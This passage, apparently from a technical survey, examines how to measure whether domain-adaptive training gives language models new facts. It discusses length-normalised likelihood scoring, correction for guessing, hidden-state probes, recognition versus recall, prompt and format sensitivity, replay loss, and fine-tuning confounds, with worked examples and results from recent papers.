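score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*) = exp[(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the option, and each *p* is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. The option with the highest score is also the one with the lowest average loss.

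This adjustment can introduce its own error. Suppose the sentence is "The antidote to dabigatran is" and one of the wrong options is protamine, which reverses a different blood thinner. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Option | Token probabilities | Product | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | protamine | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| Base | idarucizumab | 0.02, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
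| Adapted | protamine | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.24 |
| Adapted | idarucizumab | 0.02, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.35 |

The adapted model is no more likely than the base model to begin the word "idarucizumab" after this sentence. It is only better at finishing the word. That changes the answer from wrong to right under the normalised score, but protamine would still score higher under the plain product.

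Better spelling would help long wrong options too, so over many questions some of these changes would cancel out, unless the right answers tended to be longer or more technical than the wrong ones. Testers can check for this by reporting results with and without the adjustment.

### Correcting for guessing

A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time. To estimate how many answers it knows, suppose that it knows a fraction *k* and guesses uniformly among *m* options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

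*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

which rearranges to

*k* = (*mp* − 1)/(*m* − 1)

The 2023 medical probe had four options, and accuracy rose from 36.5% to 36.9% after training on biomedical abstracts:

base model: (4 × 0.365 − 1)/3 = 15.3% known

adapted model: (4 × 0.369 − 1)/3 = 15.9% known

The correction makes both the difference and its random error a third larger, so the gain is as uncertain as before.

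The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of uniform guessing. If the model could always rule out one wrong option, it would guess among three, and the same accuracies would imply that it knew only about 5% of the answers. If its guesses were right 36.5% of the time, the base model might know none of them. Domain training can also make implausible options easier to rule out, and the formula would count that improvement as new facts. So *k* is useful for showing how low these scores are, but we shouldn't treat it as a literal count of facts.

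### Questions written from the training text

Another problem with probes built on public exam questions is that the training text may never mention the facts they test. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on knowledge in language models more generally for rarely checking what a model saw during training. One solution is to write the questions from the training text.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, did this with a method they call AdaXEval. They used a collection of Japanese biomedical papers with abstracts in both Japanese and English, and the method has four steps:

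1. A program samples 10,000 documents and keeps sentences that mention at least two biomedical terms. Three language models then judge whether each sentence states a fact.
2. GPT-4.1 turns the fact into a sentence with a blank, close to the original wording, such as "Blood sugar level can be controlled by [BLANK]". It also writes a question in different words, such as "Which substance helps manage glycemic levels in the body?"
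3. GPT-4.1 writes three wrong answers on the same topic.
4. A language model removes poor questions.

The model's answer is the option with the lowest average loss per token. Zhao and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Japanese-English model separately on each language, with four passes over half a billion tokens. The last column of this table shows their accuracies after the guessing correction.

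| Language | Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Estimated share known, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Close to the original wording | 36.1% | 59.6% | 15% → 46% |
| English | Reworded | 32.6% | 54.7% | 10% → 40% |
| Japanese | Close to the original wording | 45.7% | 75.9% | 28% → 68% |
| Japanese | Reworded | 34.9% | 53.8% | 13% → 38% |

The English model started at almost the same accuracy as the 2023 medical model, but it gained 23.5 points while the medical model gained 0.4. Part of the reason must be that the questions matched the corpus and that the model was trained on the text four times. But the researchers had also added question-and-answer exercises generated from the documents, some by rules like those in the 2023 study and some by a language model. The results are good evidence that training on documents plus exercises can add facts, but they do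 not isolate the effect of raw text. The exercises may also have helped especially with the reworded questions.

The model probably did not become much better at picking options in general, because that skill should have carried over between languages, and training in one language raised accuracy in the other by only 3 to 4 points. However, the model also lost some of its knowledge in the other language, which could have hidden part of such an improvement. Familiarity with biomedical language is harder to rule out as a cause of the higher accuracy, and measuring its contribution would require a matching set of questions on held-out facts.

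Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, generate test items without using a language model. Their program extracts up to a few hundred key phrases, such as "reinforcement learning", from a field's abstracts and finds sentences on each topic in the full papers. It cuts each sentence just before a term that is typical of the topic. One item ends with "involved the use of an Experience", and the target is "Replay", which completes the name of a standard technique. The program then looks up the target's rank among all the tokens the model being tested could produce next. A rank of 1 means the model gives the target the highest probability.

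Ranks show small improvements that a right-or-wrong score would miss. But a model can complete "Experience Replay" because the two words usually appear together, even if it has not learned what the technique does. Other items test something closer to factual knowledge, such as what two mathematicians showed in 2004 about a space of evolutionary trees. The average combines both kinds of item, so it measures familiarity with a field's terms at least as much as knowledge of its facts.

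### Why perplexity is a poor substitute

Developers often track a simpler number, perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss on a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The 0.39 drop in average loss in the earlier dabigatran example lowers perplexity by about a third, whether or not the model has learned the drug.

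Sharma and colleagues tested whether perplexity follows domain knowledge. They adapted copies of Llama-2-7B to several subjects, some close to artificial intelligence and some as distant as materials science. Their reference was a set of sentence-completion items on artificial intelligence written by Claude Sonnet 4. Their main corpus-based ranks correlated closely with this reference (0.97), and perplexity agreed with it less well. When they trained one model on twelve subjects in turn, perplexity showed no clear relation to the reference. They argue that perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens have little to do with the subject.

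The comparison is somewhat biased against perplexity, because the reference items had the same form as the paper's own test. The correlation is also rough, because it comes from only a handful of models. Perplexity did agree well with the reference across base models from different families. It seems adequate for telling strong base models from weak ones, but unreliable for measuring the smaller changes that domain training makes within one model.

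Loss can rise while a model gains facts. In the AdaXEval experiment, the loss on test sentences completed with the right answer fell early in training and later rose, but accuracy kept improving for some time because the loss on the wrong answers was rising faster. Zhao and colleagues call this "loss shielding". A developer who stopped training when the loss on the right answers began to rise would have missed the later gains in accuracy.

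The opposite case, in which perplexity falls but the model learns few new facts, also seems to be common. *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAIN, a method that freezes a model's weights and learns only how much to turn its existing internal signals up or down. In GPT-2 Large, GAIN had 46,080 adjustable numbers, all of which stayed within 6% of their starting values during training. Training on a collection of old books still reduced perplexity on those books by 24%. Such small adjustments can hardly store much of the books' content.

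The researchers trained a version of GAIN with about five times as many adjustable parameters separately on five kinds of text and compared the resulting adjustments. The five sets of adjustments shared between 20 and 40% of their variance. Keeping only this shared part preserved 81% of the improvement that training on one kind of text had produced on the others. Part of what looks like adaptation to a field therefore seems to be a general correction that almost any text would produce.

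With low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights, training on medical abstracts lowered perplexity by 9.8% on medical text and by 16.2% on the old books, even though medical abstracts contain almost no facts about old books. These experiments measured perplexity, not factual recall. Most of the variance in GAIN's adjustments was specific to one kind of text, so some of it may well reflect facts. But to show that a model learned medical facts, a fall in its perplexity on medical text must at least be compared with the result for a model trained on a different field, as in the 2020 study of text classification.

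### Classifiers that read internal states

All of these probes use a model's output probabilities, but another approach looks at the calculations inside the model. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. A tester feeds in questions with candidate answers, records a hidden state for each pair, and trains a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether the answer is correct. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the classifier works on new questions, the hidden states evidently contain information that helps to tell right answers from wrong ones.

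The classifier also learns from its training examples, so the result may reflect that learning and not knowledge stored in the language model. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a survey by Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023), describes this as the main weakness of such probes. Using a linear classifier limits the problem because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs and can't do much reasoning.

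Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used linear classifiers to ask whether models have facts that they fail to express. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question. The degree of knowledge is

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use hidden states. Under this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

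The study tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 closed-book questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct answer if it had not appeared, and used another language model to mark the answers. They compared the classifier with three external scores: the probability the model gives the answer, that probability normalised for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

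One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. Gemma's answer probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the length-normalised version two, the "True" question five, and the classifier all eight.

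Averaged over all models and relations, *K* was 40% higher in relative terms with the classifier than with the best external score (for example, 0.70 against 0.50). The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from the premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A classifier trained on its hidden states scored 0.96 at telling valid from invalid conclusions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But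 the difference between the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" scored 0.89 without any training. That difference varied with validity, but the model favoured "yes" so strongly that its answer never changed. Correcting for this bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's advantage over the output probabilities shrank to 0.008.

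This is a serious problem for studies that compare a classifier with a model's yes-or-no answers, but a smaller one for *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues ranked the answers to each question, and a constant lean towards "True" would raise every answer's score without changing the order. Villuri and colleagues also tested logic and mazes, not recall of facts.

Their second objection applies more directly. When models wrote out logical conclusions, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as or better than hidden states did. A classifier might therefore succeed by recognising what correct answers usually look like. Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test questions out of the classifier's training data, which prevents it from learning the answers but not these patterns. Short names offer fewer clues than written arguments,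 so such patterns probably explain only part of Gekhman and colleagues' result.

Other recent comparisons also find small or uneven benefits from hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three points over simple features of the question, a gain within the noise. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that hidden states gave little benefit over output-based information on one test but still helped on multiple-choice questions.

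*Inside-Out* is still fairly good evidence that the three models held some facts they did not express. We should not apply the 40% figure to other models or questions. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the researchers tested only one wording of each question, although their definition of knowledge calls for testing every wording. Anyone using the method to judge domain training would also have to train separate classifiers for the base and adapted models, and check that a difference between the classifiers does not explain the gain.

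### Recognition comes before recall

Another limitation of ranking probes and classifiers is that they supply the answer, so the model only has to recognise it, not produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models learn these two skills at different times.

The researchers invented 150 facts so that they could control exactly what the models had read. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences. After each pass through the training text, they asked each model to produce the answer ("What is the cure?") and to judge correct and incorrect answers ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). The training text contained only statements, not these questions.

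Accuracy at judging whether proposed answers are correct needs its own correction for guessing. If half of the proposed answers are correct, a model that always answers yes scores 50%, so Davidson and colleagues define useful recognition as accuracy above that level. More generally, if a fraction *a* of the proposed answers is incorrect, they subtract from the accuracy the score for always giving the more common verdict, which is the larger of *a* and 1 − *a*.

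In all eight models, recognition improved before recall. For a period, a model could reliably judge answers it almost never produced. The gap between recognition and recall usually closed with enough training, but it remained in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

This matters for short runs of domain training, in which a model may see each fact only once or twice. A ranking probe could show a real gain while the model still can't answer an open question. The gain would be evidence that the model had stored a fact, but the model wouldn't meet the needs of a developer who wanted it to answer doctors' questions.

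When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. A multiple-choice probe may therefore also underestimate how much later training has damaged a model's ability to answer without options.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts in current commercial models. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the right number for little-reported events. They could recognise it for events with more coverage, and also recall it for events with more coverage still. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside the companies knows how often the training data contained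 each number. But it suggests that the gap between recognition and recall is not limited to small models.

Finally, the researchers replaced the answers to some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. In a field such as medicine, where recommendations change, a probe that tests only whether the model accepts the current answer would miss this, so the tester also has to offer the outdated one.

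## Prompting scores: what a model must do besides know the answer

A prompting test, unlike a likelihood-scored probe, usually requires the model to write its answer. This is closer to how people use models, but it also means a model can fail for several reasons other than not knowing the fact.

### Four steps in one answer

Suppose that an adapted model has stored the fact that idarucizumab reverses dabigatran, and a tester gives it this question:

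*A 74-year-old man takes an oral direct thrombin inhibitor for atrial fibrillation and is now bleeding into the brain. Which drug reverses his anticoagulant? (A) Protamine (B) Vitamin K (C) Idarucizumab (D) Andexanet alfa. Reply with one letter.*

The right answer is C. To get the mark, the model has to do four things:

1. Understand the request. A model that has mostly learned to continue text may treat the question as a page from an exam book and write the next question.
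2. Recall the fact. Here we assume that it can.
3. Reason, if the question needs it. This one never names dabigatran, so the model must work out that dabigatran is the oral direct thrombin inhibitor. If it doesn't, it may choose protamine, which reverses heparin, a more familiar drug that also blocks thrombin.
4. Write the answer in a form that the grader accepts. "A patient in this state needs idarucizumab" is correct, but a crude program that looks for the first capital letter standing alone would record option A.

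If we ignore lucky guesses, and count each step's success rate only over the cases where the earlier steps succeeded, then

score = understand × recall × reason × write

With invented numbers, the effect of domain training might look like this:

| Model | Understand | Recall | Reason | Write | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 46% |
| Adapted | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 41% |

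The adapted model recalls a fifth more facts but scores five points lower. To find which step the model gets wrong, a tester can supply the correct result of one step and see whether the final answer improves. Tsunokake and colleagues did this with the Hitachi manuals.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example of a model failing only at the last step. The prompt describes a smoker with a barrel chest and wheezing, and requests the diagnosis in JSON, a structured text format, under the labels "answer" and "explanation". After a change to the prompt's vocabulary, the model still chose the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but put it under the label "My answer is". Software looking for the label "answer" would find nothing. The study is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the example is realistic.

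### Prompts with and without examples

A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples before the question, in the same format. The examples mostly help the model understand the question and write its answer, since they show what kind of reply the tester wants.

The choice of prompt can change the conclusion about what domain training did. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that domain-trained models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a chat-style prompt, but much less with few-shot prompts. The main reason for the difference was that the models were replying in computer code, which made their answers hard to locate. A tester who used only the chat-style prompt would have mistaken what was mostly a change in answer format for lost knowledge.

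Examples can also influence the content of a reply, which makes them awkward for testing traits such as truthfulness. The same study suggests showing the question-and-answer layout without a real example.

### Free and constrained decoding

To turn a model's probabilities into text, a separate program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, a process called decoding. In free decoding, the program can pick any token. In constrained decoding, it first rules out every token that would break a required format, then rescales the rest:

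constrained *p*(token) = *p*(token) / *Z* if the format allows the token, and 0 if not

*Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose that after the bleeding question the model gives 0.55 to "The", 0.20 to "Ida", 0.15 to "C", 0.06 to "A", and 0.02 each to "B" and "D". If only the four letters are allowed, *Z* is 0.25. When the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities and the grader accepts only a letter, the model gets the mark 15% of the time with free decoding. Allowing only letters raises this to 0.15/0.25, or 60%, with the same model weights.

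*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that restricting a model's output to a set format can't lower the chance of a correct answer, provided that the correct answer fits the format and that the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. At each token of the correct answer, the constraint divides the token's original probability by the total probability of all the tokens the format allows, which is never more than 1. In tests on eleven open models, constraints that also ruled out invalid answers gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%.

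However, just requesting a format can lower accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles while requesting JSON or one of three other structured formats. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 67.1% accuracy when it answered freely, 5.8 points less when the prompt requested a format, and 8.0 points less when the decoder also enforced the format. The constraint applied to the reasoning as well as the final answer, so this result does not contradict the proof. Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format without enforcement.

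The best way to compare a base model with an adapted one seems to be to let both reason freely and constrain only the final answer. This removes most failures in writing the answer but can hide earlier ones, because a model that processed the question as a page from an exam book would still output a letter.

### Sensitivity to layout

Small changes in a prompt's layout can also affect scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, varying only details such as capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options. The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. Gaps remained with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

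Domain training often changes a score by only a point or two, and the choice of prompt layout can easily change it by more. Testing both models with the same layout only partly solves this, because a layout can suit one model better than another. When Sclar and colleagues compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a lead of at least two points under one layout became a deficit of at least two points under another 14% of the time. A base model and its adapted version are presumably more alike than those two, but training on raw text could well change which layouts suit the model.

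Most of these results come from likelihood scoring, in which the probability of each option still depends on the text before it. Layout can therefore influence the multiple-choice accuracy that Doll and colleagues measured with one example before each question, although they describe it as independent of formatting and style. This accuracy is surely less affected by style than a judge's preference between two essays.

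Later work suggests that scoring methods cause much of the prompt sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models twelve versions of each prompt. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When the model wrote its answers and another language model judged whether their meaning was correct, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. On mathematics problems, a rule-based grader that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the judge's.

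This is good evidence that average scores can be stable while individual answers change. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all twelve prompts, and only 52% of the graduate-level science questions did. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples, so one wording was rarely the best or worst for every example.

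The strongest models now seem much less sensitive to prompt style. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested three prompt styles on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% under all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores that close to 100% have little room to vary, and the test requires almost no stored legal facts. Two small models scored around 60%, with no statistically significant differences between styles, but Ku could not rule out differences of more than two points. Many domain-adapted models are small and open, so their developers still need to test several prompt layouts.

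### What raw text does to an assistant

Journal abstracts and court opinions contain few questions followed by answers, so Cheng and colleagues added reading-comprehension texts to their training text. An instruction-tuned model can lose more from training on raw text than a model that has only been pre-trained, because its developer has taught it to reply to requests in a fixed layout, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Raw text contains neither requests nor markers, but training on it changes the weights that produce the replies, and the loss does not reward the model for continuing to reply well.

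Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect by training the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on recent news articles. Their benchmarks included IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They graded the GSM8K answers both strictly, requiring the final answer in a set form, and more leniently.

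| News text | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K, lenient | GSM8K, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 63.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| 100 million tokens | 29.2 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| 500 million tokens | 26.8 | 65.4 | 68.1 | 59.7 |
| 1 billion tokens | 22.6 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 55.4 |

The model became much worse at following instructions while its score on the exam rose slightly. The two mathematics columns grade the same task, one strictly and one leniently. The strict score fell by 19.6 points and the lenient score by 7.1, so nearly two thirds of the drop in the strict score came from correct answers in the wrong format.

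Jindal and colleagues avoided most of the damage by training the original pre-trained model on the news instead, and then adding the weight changes that instruction tuning had made:

new weights = pre-trained weights after news training + (instruction-tuned weights − original pre-trained weights)

With a billion tokens of news, this model scored 37.5 on IFEval and 67.5 on MMLU. On mathematics it scored 73.2 under lenient grading but only 49.5 under strict grading, so it could solve the problems but often did not write the answer in the required format. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) uses low-rank adaptation to try a similar transfer on Portuguese well-drilling reports.

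The method needs the pre-trained model, which some developers don't release. In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) looked for a way to train an instruction-tuned model directly. They turned sentences from the domain text into requests and replies. In one type of exercise, the model had to fill in a phrase missing from a sentence. In another, it had to extract a sentence's subject, verb and object.

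They compared this with ordinary next-word training on news articles and scientific papers, then tested the models on questions about those documents. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for words that appear in the same order in the model's answer and the reference answer. Ordinary training of all the weights reduced the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the news questions from 34.7 to 0.2. Even a wrong answer in normal English would usually share a few words with the reference, so a score of 0.2 suggests that the model had almost stopped producing usable answers. Training on the request-and-reply exercises gave scores of 35.5 to 36.8.

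But the collapse was an exception. After ordinary training, the same Llama model scored 39.4 on the scientific questions, almost unchanged from 39.5. With low-rank adaptation, it scored 37.2 on the news questions. A small Qwen model did not collapse in any setting. The request-and-reply exercises beat ordinary training in 19 of 24 comparisons, but often by less than a point, and Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The study shows that training on raw text can ruin an assistant's answers, but that the outcome depends heavily on the model, the text and the training method.

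### New facts and shorter answers

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) separate knowledge from answer format more clearly than other recent work. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from each of two fields. One set came from energy and engineering documents, the other from biomedical papers published after the models' release. They then asked 512 closed-book questions about the same facts in new wordings, and three other language models checked the answers. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 15.2 points across the six combinations of model and field.

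General benchmarks told a different story.

| Benchmark | How the model answers | Average change in score | Median words, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: checkable instructions | In writing | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| MATH-500: competition mathematics | In writing | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard: varied reasoning tasks | In writing | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+: programming | In writing | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
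| MMLU: exam questions | By likelihood scoring | −0.4 | none |

Scores on the four benchmarks with written answers fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores hardly changed. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the grading program could not read rose from 6% to 45%. The likely cause is that the new training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' usual replies to general instructions averaged about 340. When asked after training to write a letter to a friend entirely in lowercase, one model replied, "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

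The training probably damaged the models' reasoning as well as their ability to write answers in the right format, because a model that cuts a mathematics solution from 242 words to 42 has less room to work the problem out. MMLU also differs from the other benchmarks in subject as well as in scoring, which weakens the contrast between them. Scoring MMLU by both likelihood and written answers would have shown more directly how much of the loss came from writing.

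Shi and colleagues' remedy supports their explanation. Before the training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions once. During training, every batch contained equal numbers of new facts and these saved answers, and the loss had two parts:

total loss = loss on the new answers + 0.25 × replay loss

At each position in a saved answer, the replay loss compares the original model's probabilities *p*₀ with the current model's probabilities *p*:

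replay loss = sum over all tokens *v* of *p*₀(*v*) × log[*p*₀(*v*) / *p*(*v*)]

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With replay, the average decline across all five benchmarks was 2.4 points instead of 28.1. The models still learned the facts, gaining 15.5 points on the new questions. Their replies to IFEval requests were about 85% as long as the originals.

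The penalty's effect depended on which text the researchers applied it to. IFEval still fell by 43 points when they applied the same kind of penalty to the short domain answers. It fell by 14 when they used text the model had generated outside the chat format, and by 2.6 when they used the model's own replies to instructions. So the model could learn the facts without losing its behaviour as an assistant.

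Replay prevents the damage, so it can't show whether a damaged model still has its old abilities. Other experiments suggest that it often does. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an earlier task dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one, which seems too fast for the facts to have disappeared. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on invented biographies and then on new people only. Its recall of some of the old biographies collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly. The old biographies never reappeared in training, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. With a different set of new people, recall declined steadily without recovering. A low prompting score can therefore mean either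 that the model has lost the facts or that it still stores them but doesn't produce them when prompted.

InstructReplay is limited evidence about DAPT because its models trained on questions and answers, for only 300 steps, whereas DAPT uses raw text. Raw text has no short answers to imitate, and might push a model towards writing long prose or not replying at all. Jindal and colleagues' results are more direct evidence of the effect of raw text, and they also show instruction following getting worse while a multiple-choice score holds up.

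### Higher scores without new facts

The opposite error is to credit domain training with new facts when the model has only become better at taking the test. Suppose that both models would answer 60% of the questions correctly if the grader could read every reply. The base model gives a readable reply to 80% of the questions and the adapted model to 98%. If readability has nothing to do with difficulty, their scores are

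base model: 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

adapted model: 0.98 × 0.60 = 59%

The adapted model gains 11 points without learning anything about the field. General instruction data can raise a score without any domain text, as it did for finance and law in the 2023 experiment. Choosing a prompt that suits the adapted model can also create a gain, a problem in comparisons of medical models.

The experiments with constrained decoding and different layouts changed scores without changing any weights, which shows how large such effects can be. Testers can check for them by reporting the share of unreadable answers for both models and trying several prompts on each. Scoring only the readable answers does not fully solve the problem, because a model may answer easy questions clearly and ramble on hard ones.

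## Fine-tuning gains: when they show stored facts and when they do not

An adapted model may store more facts than its base model but answer in the wrong form. One remedy is to teach both models the form. To measure a fine-tuning gain, a tester trains both models on the same labelled examples, such as exam questions with their answers, and compares them on other questions from the same task.

Take the two invented models that answered the question about the bleeding patient. The adapted model recalled 60% of the facts and the base model 50%, but the adapted model scored 41% and the base model 46%. Suppose that fine-tuning brings both models to 99% at understanding the request and at writing an acceptable answer, and changes nothing else:

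base model: 0.99 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 47%

adapted model: 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 56%

A five-point deficit has become a nine-point gain, and only the difference in recall explains it. This works in practice only if the training makes the two models equal at everything except recall and doesn't change what either can recall.

### Giving every model the same practice

There is good evidence that enough fine-tuning can cancel a difference in practice at a task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones that had used the same amount of computation. At around that time, developers had begun to add instructions and question-and-answer text to their pre-training data. To measure the newer models'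 advantage, the researchers fitted this equation:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*

Here *r* is the score from random guessing, *C* is the computation used in pre-training, and *c* is the value of log *C* below which models only guess. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computation.

They then fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data and fitted the equation again. For multiple-choice tests, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of benchmarks other than MMLU, and for GSM8K, the school mathematics test, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems.

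| Test | Newer models' advantage | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge: school science, with lettered options | 12.0 points | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag: common sense, with lettered options | 11.4 points | 0.9 |

None of the remaining differences was statistically significant. The researchers also created the advantage deliberately by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU than the untouched ones, and further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the difference to 0.6. The newer models' advantage on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag also disappeared without any fine-tuning when the researchers scored the likelihood of each answer's text instead of listing the options by letter. So the newer models were mostly better at multiple-choice questions,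 and did not necessarily know more.

Developers who mix exam-style questions into a domain corpus could easily create the same kind of advantage. Fine-tuning the base model too is a good way to remove it, but any gap that remains could still come from any other difference between the models.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, two of them medical. It used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking the models. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's own training data before testing it raised average agreement from 0.52 to 0.76. One set of closed-book questions had ranked the models very differently from the other benchmarks,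 and its agreement with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

After fine-tuning, scores on the medical benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with scores on the mathematics benchmarks (0.77) as with each other (0.80), and a single factor explained 86% of the variance in all the scores. A fine-tuned score on a medical exam therefore seems to reflect a model's general strength more than its knowledge of medicine. This is partly because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, whereas an adapted model is the same size as its base. Still, anyone who finds a gain on a medical exam should also fine-tune and test the adapted model and its base on an unrelated subject. If the adapted model gains as much there, medical facts are an unlikely explanation.

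The result can also depend on which labelled examples the tester picks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose an alternative that needs only one labelled example. They first train the model on that example with reinforcement learning, then on the unlabelled test questions, rewarding answers that match the majority of the model's own attempts.

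On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, this raised the score of Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 21.9% to 42.3%. The model had read no new medical text, and the case notes were in the prompt, so most of the gain must have come from handling the task better. Practice alone can therefore produce a far larger gain than the few points that domain training usually adds.

### How a gain can arise without new facts

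Many fine-tuning tasks supply the text that contains the answer, so a model can improve at them without recalling any facts. Comparing medical questions and sorting court opinions, which showed the largest gains in the 2023 experiment, are both tasks of this kind.

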